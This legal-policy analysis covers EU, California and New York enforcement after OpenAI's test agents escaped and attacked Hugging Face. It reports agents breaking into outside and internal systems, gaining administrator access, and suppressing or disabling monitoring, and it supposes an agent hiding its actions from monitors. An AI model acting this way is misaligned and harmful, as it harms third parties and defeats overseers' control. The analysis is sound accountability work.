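The October inquiry seems to have been a way to gather information rather than the formal proceedings that must come before a fine, so the word "investigating" may overstate it. Punto Informatico describes requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August. It is unclear whether the AI Office sent new requests in October or the report refers to the earlier ones. In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations.

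Virkkunen also told the journalists that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models had behaved unexpectedly. She said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office was still analyzing the answers to its first requests. She added that several American states were also investigating. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the same incidents.

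Virkkunen said one reason for the gaps in the Commission's knowledge is that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Not knowing could help a company accused of deliberately hiding an incident, but it would be a poor defense against a charge of negligence, because the Act requires providers to track serious incidents as well as report them.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

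OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply to their tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. An unreleased model that hacks a real company does not fit easily into these concepts, and Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to it.

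Four members of the European Parliament share this concern, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act. They argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. They also regret that the EU shelved separate AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers accountable for harm.

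The Commission rejects the lawmakers' claim, but its explanations have varied. In September it told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. On this reading, a developer that tests a dangerous model without proper containment breaches the Act even if the model never escapes.

The Commission's explanations in October were narrower. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official cited by Punto Informatico said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

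Under the October version, the Commission has to wait until a model escapes and then show an effect in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, so the Commission would probably have to point to harm to the company's European users or operations. It might also argue that a model operating on another company's servers is undergoing testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover. The companies could reply that this exception concerns planned trials, not accidents.

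The objection is much weaker if the model was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, because the exclusion covers only the period before release. The November questions therefore covered two facts that could decide the dispute, namely which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe. Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal disputes with the companies, which the Court of Justice would have to settle.

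Even if the Act applies, some of the Commission's powers do not suit these incidents. For example, withdrawing a model from the market is no use if the model is not on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that a provider can also claim that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He suggests checking whether companies have kept their commitments under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. Pandit also thinks regulators should clarify what they can require, which might include cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem.

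Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether a similar defense for AI developers would require only that they did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what they did to prevent it. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct, which points toward the second approach.

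### Dialogue first, with a small staff

The AI Office prefers informal compliance dialogues with providers to fines. The European Commission calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice" and said before August that the office would continue and perhaps intensify them. They can produce information quickly, because a company may be more open in a discussion than in a case that could end in a fine. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the talks have changed anything. Regnier says the rules are working because they have already made providers give information to regulators, but he has declined to give details.

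Before the powers took effect, several civil-society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers that build the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the August requests were a necessary first step but could not enforce the Act on their own.

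Staffing may limit how much the office can do. WTOP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had worked only on the August requests, there would have been roughly one for each company. The whole office had about 125 staff in early October, and the Digital Omnibus gave them more AI systems to handle without setting a budget. Benifei and Pandit both think the office needs more people and more technical expertise, and Benifei also wants guarantees of its independence.

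The scientific panel makes up for some of this. It has 60 independent members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it sent requests for information. Accounts of the October meeting mention advice but no formal alert.

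Outside experts cannot solve the problem of getting access to models. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and an unnamed EU official told AFP that such a delay could happen again. The official also admitted that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology.

### No formal case by early December

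Public accounts up to 2 December mention no formal proceedings, preliminary findings or fines against a model provider. On that day, Mätzler published advice on how providers should handle the August requests, which he still called the office's first. Less than a month earlier, Virkkunen had said formal investigations were possible.

The Commission may have opened a case without announcing it. It has revealed its steps gradually and has not named the companies that received its August requests. The November questions became public because Virkkunen mentioned them to four journalists during a visit to Lisbon.

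## California: civil penalties under SB 53

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for any of four failures listed in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the attorney general can sue. The section doesn't specify how to count violations or measure severity. Nobody appears to have sought a penalty under it so far, so the courts haven't had a chance to settle either question.

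### The four failures

A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or send a "compliant" document, so a framework or report that leaves out something the act requires also breaks the law. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires the framework to cover ten subjects. A large developer's transparency report must contain eleven items, which range from the languages the model supports to the involvement of outside evaluators. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

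Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A heavily redacted framework can therefore still comply. An attorney general who doubted a redaction would need to see the original to prove that the framework didn't comply.

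The second failure is making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely but carelessly told the public that a model could not help anyone build a weapon could therefore expose the company to a penalty.

The third is failing to report a critical safety incident. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that monitors its models less closely may have less to report. But a company's framework must describe how it identifies incidents, and a company that neglected the monitoring it had promised could instead be penalized for that. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, according to a September bill analysis by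 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The act partly addresses this objection by letting a developer amend its report later.

Only one kind of reportable incident requires no harm, and much will depend on how a court interprets it. If an agent working inside a company hid its actions from the company's monitoring software, the state could argue that this was the deception the act describes. The company could reply that the episode did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the definition also requires. A company that believed this in good faith might never file a report, and the state might never learn of the episode.

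The last violation is a company's failure to follow its own framework. If a company commits in its framework to an outside evaluation before each release but skips one, it violates the act, even if the model turns out to be harmless and even though the act doesn't require the evaluation.

The penalty clause omits some of the act's duties. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, but skipping the review is not one of the four failures the clause lists. The attorney general could probably still seek a penalty for a skipped review through the framework, which must describe how the company revisits and updates the document. The clause also omits retaliation against whistleblowers, which the Labor Code covers, so the attorney general can't collect SB 53's $1 million penalty for it. An employee who sues over retaliation can recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows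 that the protected disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

### Who can be penalized and who can sue

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general would need another law to penalize a smaller frontier developer that neglected its duties under the act.

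The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Business groups argued that this leaves a gap because a small company can build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The expert group that Governor Newsom had convened on frontier AI made a similar point and cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The objection is fair about danger but weaker for penalties, since a fine for a missing web page could close a company with little revenue. A lower cap for smaller developers would have addressed both concerns, but the act leaves smaller developers out.

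Only the attorney general can sue, so district attorneys and city attorneys cannot seek the penalty even if they have strong evidence. Cities can't address this with their own ordinances, because the act overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If the attorney general decides that a case is not worth the staff time, the company pays no penalty under SB 53. The attorney general is elected, and a successor could have different priorities.

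The clause provides only for civil penalties, so a court can't use it to order a company to finish its evaluations or take a model off the market. The attorney general can ask for such orders under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### How many violations?

The maximum penalty for a whole case depends on how a court counts violations. The clause refers to "a compliant document", "a statement" and "an incident", which suggests counting each one separately. Two missing reports would probably be two violations, and one false claim on a website would be one violation however many people read it.

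Breaches of a framework are harder to count. Suppose that a company promises three outside evaluations before every release and then releases four models in a year without any of them. A court could find:

- one violation, because the company has one framework and failed to comply with it, for a maximum of $1 million;
- four violations, one for each release, for a maximum of $4 million;
- twelve violations, one for each evaluation it skipped, for a maximum of $12 million.

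The state could argue for a higher count of violations because courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The company would answer that a penalty clause should give fair warning of what it punishes, and that this clause refers to a framework as a whole, not to each promise in it. Counting one violation per release seems the most reasonable compromise, since each release is a separate decision to go ahead without the promised checks, but the text doesn't require it.

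The same problem arises when a failure continues. If a company sends a required summary 40 days late, the maximum is $1 million if the delay is one violation and $40 million if each day is a new one. The single-violation reading is stronger, because laws with daily penalties usually state them explicitly, as New York's act does for failures to register, and SB 53 has no such provision. On that reading, however, a company that is a year late faces the same maximum as one that is a week late. The court could order more for the longer delay by treating it as more severe, but once the penalty reached $1 million, the company would have no further financial reason under SB 53 to publish.

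One lapse can also lead to several kinds of violation. A company that skipped a promised evaluation, reported having done it, and left the real results out of its transparency report would have broken its framework, made a false statement and published a deficient document. The clause does not stop the attorney general from seeking a penalty for each, up to $3 million in total. The company could argue that the state was punishing the same conduct three times, and a court might consider that when setting the amounts.

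### What "severity" means

The act sets a maximum penalty but no minimum, so a court could order a very small one for a trivial violation. It does not list the factors that make a violation severe. The harm done, the danger created, how long the violation lasted and what the company knew all seem relevant, but a court could weigh them in many ways.

An earlier version of the bill offers some guidance. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out amendments, which the bill's author had accepted, that based penalty caps on whether the developer acted knowingly and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The cap was $10,000 if neither was true, $100,000 if only one was true, and $1 million if both were true. A repeat violation that met both conditions had a cap of $10 million.

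The state could argue that these two questions still show what lawmakers meant by "severity". A defendant could reply that the legislature removed the tiers and chose a single cap instead. Both arguments have some merit, but knowledge and danger are sensible starting points for a court even without the drafting history.

The clause refers to the severity of the violation, so a company's wealth is less likely to affect the penalty. On the clause's ordinary meaning, companies with revenues of $600 million and $60 billion would owe about the same for the same violation.

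The act also gives companies no right to correct a mistake before the state sues. The July amendments had allowed 30 days to fix a first violation in the lowest tier, and the business groups wanted at least 60. They complained that a $1 million penalty "for a possible paperwork error" was excessive. The clause does cover minor errors, but $1 million is the maximum. A court that gave weight to severity would order far less for a late form, and a company that corrected the error quickly would have a good argument for a small penalty.

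### Can a weak framework escape penalty?

Because SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own, a developer can write a weak framework and keep to it. The committee wrote that developers only have to explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks.

A company could knowingly release a dangerous model, and the attorney general would still struggle to find a violation of SB 53. For example, a developer's framework might say that its own staff will test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and that senior managers will then decide what to do about the results. If the tests go badly, the managers could release the model anyway and the company could publish an accurate summary of the tests and the decision. The company would have published its documents, told the truth and kept its promises, and no reportable incident would have occurred.

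The state's best reply would be that the framework was deficient from the start. The act requires a framework to describe how the developer applies safeguards based on its test results, and "the managers will decide" arguably doesn't describe anything. But a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which is an easy standard to meet. The July 2025 version of the bill required "specific detail".

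That version would also have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the company had followed its framework and identified any part too unclear to assess. The legislature dropped the audits in September 2025. Without them, the attorney general will mostly learn of a broken promise from an employee, an investigation or the company's own disclosures.

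A company can also weaken its framework. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, but the act doesn't say that the justification must be a good one. The company could therefore relax a safeguard, release a model under the new rule and publish the new framework a few weeks later.

Supporters of the law answer that it binds companies even though they write their own commitments. Anthropic, which backed the bill, wrote to the legislature that companies would have to keep the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties", and that without the law they might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Several of the largest developers had already published frameworks before the law existed. Each now has to keep its commitments or weaken them in view of its customers, employees and critics.

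This reply is convincing about secret breaches, which SB 53 makes riskier. It is less convincing about companies that openly weaken their frameworks, because the law relies on other people to object and won't stop a company if nobody does.

SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation gives a very large developer little financial reason to follow its framework, but also little reason to make the framework vaguer. A higher cap would make developers more likely to keep their existing promises, but it might lead them to make fewer new ones unless the law set a minimum standard too.

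### From SB 1047 to the $1 million cap

California nearly adopted much larger penalties in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. If a model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model with $100 million of training computation, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

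SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general ask a court for damages and for orders to stop a violation. Companies operating large computing clusters would have faced separate penalties of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones.

Newsom vetoed the bill. The committee quotes part of his veto message, in which he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object there to the size of the penalties, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

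When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it dealt with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Lawmakers added the transparency duties that July and changed the penalties for violating them before the bill passed in September.

| Version | Maximum penalty | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of training computation; 30% for a repeat | Harm or imminent danger |
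| SB 53, early July 2025 | Amounts left blank | Whether the violation was willful or reckless |
| SB 53, amendments agreed in mid-July 2025 | $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million; $10 million for a repeat of the most serious kind | Knowledge and danger |
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million per violation | Severity |

The committee explains that the September amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly passed the bill a week later, on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*.

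The last change cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million cap applied only to a developer that had knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. The cap for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. For lesser violations, the cap rose from $10,000 or $100,000 to $1 million, although the severity rule should keep most penalties for minor failures low. California no longer sets a higher cap for repeat violations, but New York does.

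Some web pages still give $10 million as the maximum penalty under SB 53, but they describe the bill as it stood before September 2025. Other signs of an outdated summary are a $100 million revenue threshold, compulsory audits from 2030 and incident reports that go to the attorney general. A court can now order at most $1 million per violation, although Wiener's statement to the legislature that the bill would "establish a penalty of $1 million per violation", according to a transcript published by CalMatters, could suggest a fixed amount.

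### The Office of Emergency Services and the yearly reports

Until September 2025, the bill required incident reports to go to the attorney general. The enacted law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. That office is probably better able to respond to an emergency, but the change means that the office receiving the reports is no longer the one that can sue.

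The office must review every incident report from developers, but may choose whether to review reports from the public. Only staff with a specific need to know may see large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

The act allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but doesn't require it to. The attorney general's office would presumably count as such an agency, but the attorney general could still never see a late or evasive report. The public can't check whether this has happened, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

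The Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rules instead, but breaking them would also violate SB 53.

Each year from 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will summarize the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general will summarize the reports received from whistleblowers. Both summaries must combine the information and remove names, so they may show whether incidents are becoming more common but not which companies were involved. The act does not require either summary to cover penalties, so the public will probably learn of an SB 53 case only when the attorney general files it or announces a settlement.

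### Later bills and the first year of enforcement

It is unclear whether SB 813 and AB 1405, two California AI bills of September 2026, change these penalties. Section 22757.15 applies only to violations of SB 53's chapter of the code, so a bill that created duties elsewhere would need its own penalty or an amendment to this section. AB 1405 was originally about auditing, and in July 2025 the committee mentioned it among measures that would require AI audits or set up a system for them. Audits would help the state discover violations more than they would raise the maximum penalty.

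By mid-November 2026, more than ten months after SB 53 took effect, there was no public sign that Attorney General Rob Bonta had asked a court for a penalty under it. California sued OpenAI under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which does not mention SB 53. The state could still bring an SB 53 case against OpenAI or another developer. In September, the Attorney General's Office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

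## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the way it tests its models. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta based the case on two laws that predate SB 53 and do not mention AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets a court stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right or safety interest that the public shares.

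No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Most come from the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which pleads its facts on "information and belief", meaning that the state thinks they are true but does not claim to know them firsthand. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later.

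### The subpoena and the 80 incidents

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued less than seven weeks later.

The state and OpenAI disagree about whether the company cooperated in those weeks. The state says OpenAI answered with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has also not answered "detailed questions" about the attacks. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and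 will continue to.

OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state objects that the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The total is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

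Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It is unclear what OpenAI counts as losing control, so an agent that looked up a web page it was not supposed to reach might count the same as one that broke into another company's servers. The total is good evidence that OpenAI's containment failed repeatedly, but weak evidence of how dangerous the typical failure was.

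The lawsuit gives the state another way to find out, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can settle disputes over what they must produce. This may be one reason Bonta sued so soon, although he could also have asked a court to enforce the subpoena.

### What the state says OpenAI did wrong

The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It says OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. It also says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

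Removing safeguards is probably the weakest of these points by itself, because a developer has to test a model without its refusal training to learn the worst it can do. The main protection during such a test is the test environment and the people watching it, so the allegations about containment and monitoring matter more. KPBS reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, and the state can use that admission.

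Much of the complaint is about incidents other than the one at Hugging Face. The state says that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to or attacked software databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. In June 2026, they allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The agents also allegedly compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

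The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different accusations. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the state has a strong claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly". If they never noticed the signs, the company was careless, and "knowingly" would have to refer to its general awareness that its models were dangerous. The state will need OpenAI's internal records to show which happened.

### The Unfair Competition Law

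A business practice breaks the Unfair Competition Law if it is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, and the state can then treat that violation as unfair competition as well. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived.

According to International Business Times UK, the state mainly claims that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed its agents to access other organizations' systems without authorization. The first claim fits the ban on fraudulent practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but was breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI could answer that the assurances were true when it made them, or too general to mislead anyone.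 A court would have to compare the exact wording of each statement with what the company knew at the time.

The state is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) gives the same figure per violation. The $2,500 penalty is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million. If a court counted 80 loss-of-control events as one violation each and held both named defendants liable, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000.

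The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The state could argue for this because it alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. With a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. A judge would probably hesitate to impose anything close to that over statements that few customers may have read, but could set a much smaller sum for each violation. The maximum of $2,500 per violation therefore doesn't limit the total in the way that SB 53's cap does, since SB 53 penalizes a limited set of documents, statements and reports.

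OpenAI's wealth can also affect the size of the penalty. Under section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code, a court setting a penalty for unfair competition considers factors such as the defendant's assets and net worth, the seriousness of the misconduct and whether it was willful. SB 53 mentions only the severity of the violation.

### Public nuisance

Under California law, a nuisance is public only if it affects a whole community or a large group, according to International Business Times UK. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing meets this standard because escaped agents could reach any computer connected to the internet, including those used by power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks. It also argues that the potential harm to companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users outweighs the benefit of unsafe testing to society.

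The main difficulty is likely to be the gap between the harm that has happened and the harm that might happen. The known victims are a limited number of organizations, and no agent is alleged to have shut down a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI could argue that a few contained incidents are not a nuisance affecting the public. The state would reply that it does not have to wait for a disaster when the company has lost control more than 80 times.

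OpenAI could also argue that any nuisance is over because it has strengthened its safeguards since July. Bonta seems to have anticipated this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report, he notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, the company published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that is right, the danger could grow even as the safeguards improve.

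The weighing of harm against social value could go either way. Testing dangerous models has value because it shows developers what a model can do before they release it. The state avoids an objection on that ground by challenging only unsafe testing. The court would then have to decide whether OpenAI could have run the same tests more safely at a reasonable cost, a much narrower and more technical question than whether AI development is dangerous.

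Neither law exempts models that a company has not yet released. California can therefore avoid the dispute over unreleased models that complicates the EU's inquiry into the same events.

### Court orders and surrender of profits

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and abatement means ending a nuisance. The state wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget. A court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying such an order.

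For a company with OpenAI's revenue, a court order is probably a more serious threat than the penalties. If a judge barred OpenAI from testing its most capable models until an outside expert approved the test environment, and approval took three months, OpenAI would lose three months to competitors that faced no such order. But an order requiring the company to keep the safeguards it has added since July would have almost no effect on it.

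The judge would also have to decide what safeguards are adequate. SB 53 sets no safety standard, so the state is in effect asking a court to write one for a single company. An order to use "adequate monitoring" might be too vague to enforce, while a detailed one could be out of date within months. Monitoring is hard to specify at present. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI's agents could disable monitoring, a court would want to know more than whether it was installed.

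The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement) and to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition. These remedies have no fixed cap, but the state would have to connect particular profits to the misconduct, and an agent's escape from a test brings in no revenue. The state could try to show that OpenAI saved money by skipping safeguards, or that customers paid for its products because they believed its safety assurances. OpenAI would answer that people buy ChatGPT because it is useful. The sum could be very large or close to zero, and there is too little public evidence to say which is more likely.

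The caption of the complaint lists civil penalties and "equitable relief", a category that includes injunctions and disgorgement. KPBS's report that the state is seeking "monetary damages" is imprecise, because damages compensate victims. Hugging Face would probably have to file its own lawsuit against OpenAI to recover its losses.

### Does SB 53 play any part?

The state does not seem to be seeking penalties under SB 53. Neither the caption nor the introduction to the complaint cites that law. The caption cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, where the Unfair Competition Law begins, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on abating public nuisances. Press accounts describe only these two claims and give the penalty as $2,500 per violation, with no mention of $1 million.

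The state could still cite a breach of SB 53 as one of OpenAI's unlawful practices, because the Unfair Competition Law borrows from other laws. A caption need not list every law borrowed this way. Citing SB 53 would add little money. The main benefit would be that the court could order OpenAI to comply with SB 53, which the act's own penalty clause does not allow.

Bonta's office does not appear to have explained why it left out SB 53 penalties, so the several possible reasons are all inferences.

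The most convincing explanation is that SB 53 penalizes companies for breaching disclosure duties or their own frameworks, not for harm their agents do. The Hugging Face attack may not have been a reportable incident under the act, because nobody is known to have died or been injured. The state could have accused OpenAI of making false statements or breaking its framework, but the attack would only have been background to those claims.

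A second reason is that the act's penalty clause provides only for money. Bonta wants OpenAI to change how it tests models, so he needed a law that allows injunctions, regardless of how he pursued penalties.

He may also have lacked evidence. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the state has to show what happened inside the company, and it said it had received very little evidence. It could try to add an SB 53 claim later, once it has seen more documents. The allegation that OpenAI broke its "own internal policies" is close to what such a claim would need, but those policies are not necessarily part of the published framework. The October discovery that agents could disable monitoring might also support a claim, because SB 53 requires developers to report some cases of models deceiving them, though OpenAI may already have filed a confidential report about it with the Office of Emergency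 Services.

SB 53's low cap is a weaker explanation. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 equals the maximum for 400 violations of the Unfair Competition Law by one defendant, so the cap would matter only if the state expected to prove a few breaches of SB 53 but thousands of acts of unfair competition.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Fortune (2026) asked. The absence of SB 53 from the November complaint does not show that the accusation was wrong, because the accusation concerned a release and the complaint concerns testing.

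### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He told reporters that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

The claim about other laboratories is largely accurate. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their models entered systems they should not have. These disclosures could help OpenAI in court, particularly on public nuisance, where a judge might ask what a careful developer would have done differently. If no laboratory knew how to contain these agents, OpenAI's failure looks less reckless. The disclosures aren't a defense in themselves, though, since a company can break the law in the same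 way as its competitors. The state could also answer that a developer that cannot contain a model should not test it on systems with a route to the internet.

Some of the allegations concern OpenAI alone, especially the misleading assurances and the refusal to hand over details. The 80 incidents are harder to interpret because, without comparable counts from other companies, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI loses control of its agents more often or just looks more carefully. OpenAI supplied the number that Bonta now uses against it, so a competitor that has not counted its own incidents might conclude that it is safer not to start. Bonta would presumably say that he is suing over the incidents and the secrecy, and that OpenAI would have been in a better position if it had disclosed all the incidents.

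In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that "without proper safeguards" capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The company could cite these statements as evidence of openness, but the state could cite them as close to an admission that the safeguards in July were inadequate.

A court order would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could continue testing as before. However, a ruling that unsafe testing is a public nuisance would be a warning to every developer in the state.

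### Where the case stands

Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By the end of the month there were no reports that OpenAI had filed a formal answer or that the court had ruled.

The first ruling may concern the law more than the facts. Defendants in cases like this often ask the judge to dismiss a claim before trial, and the public nuisance claim is an obvious target because it is unclear how far that doctrine covers software that might cause harm. The answer also matters to other states. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, also with claims that include unfair practices and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.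 By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users. Unlike those cases, which involve a product already on sale, California's concerns what a company does in its laboratory before it has anything to sell.

The case could also end in a settlement, and OpenAI might accept outside checks on its testing without admitting that it broke the law. California has financial reasons to prefer that to a long court case. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. So Bonta may be reluctant to ask for an order that would stop OpenAI from training new models.

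## New York: RAISE Act penalties and the new DIGIT office

From 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. The state has also created DIGIT, a permanent office to administer the law, inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers.

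The penalties come from a chapter amendment, which in New York is a bill that revises a law the governor has just signed. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it as S8828 in January 2026. The Assembly passed it on 11 March and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

### What the attorney general can punish

Section 1427 of the General Business Law penalizes the same four failures as SB 53: deficient or missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. The penalty again depends on severity, with no minimum.

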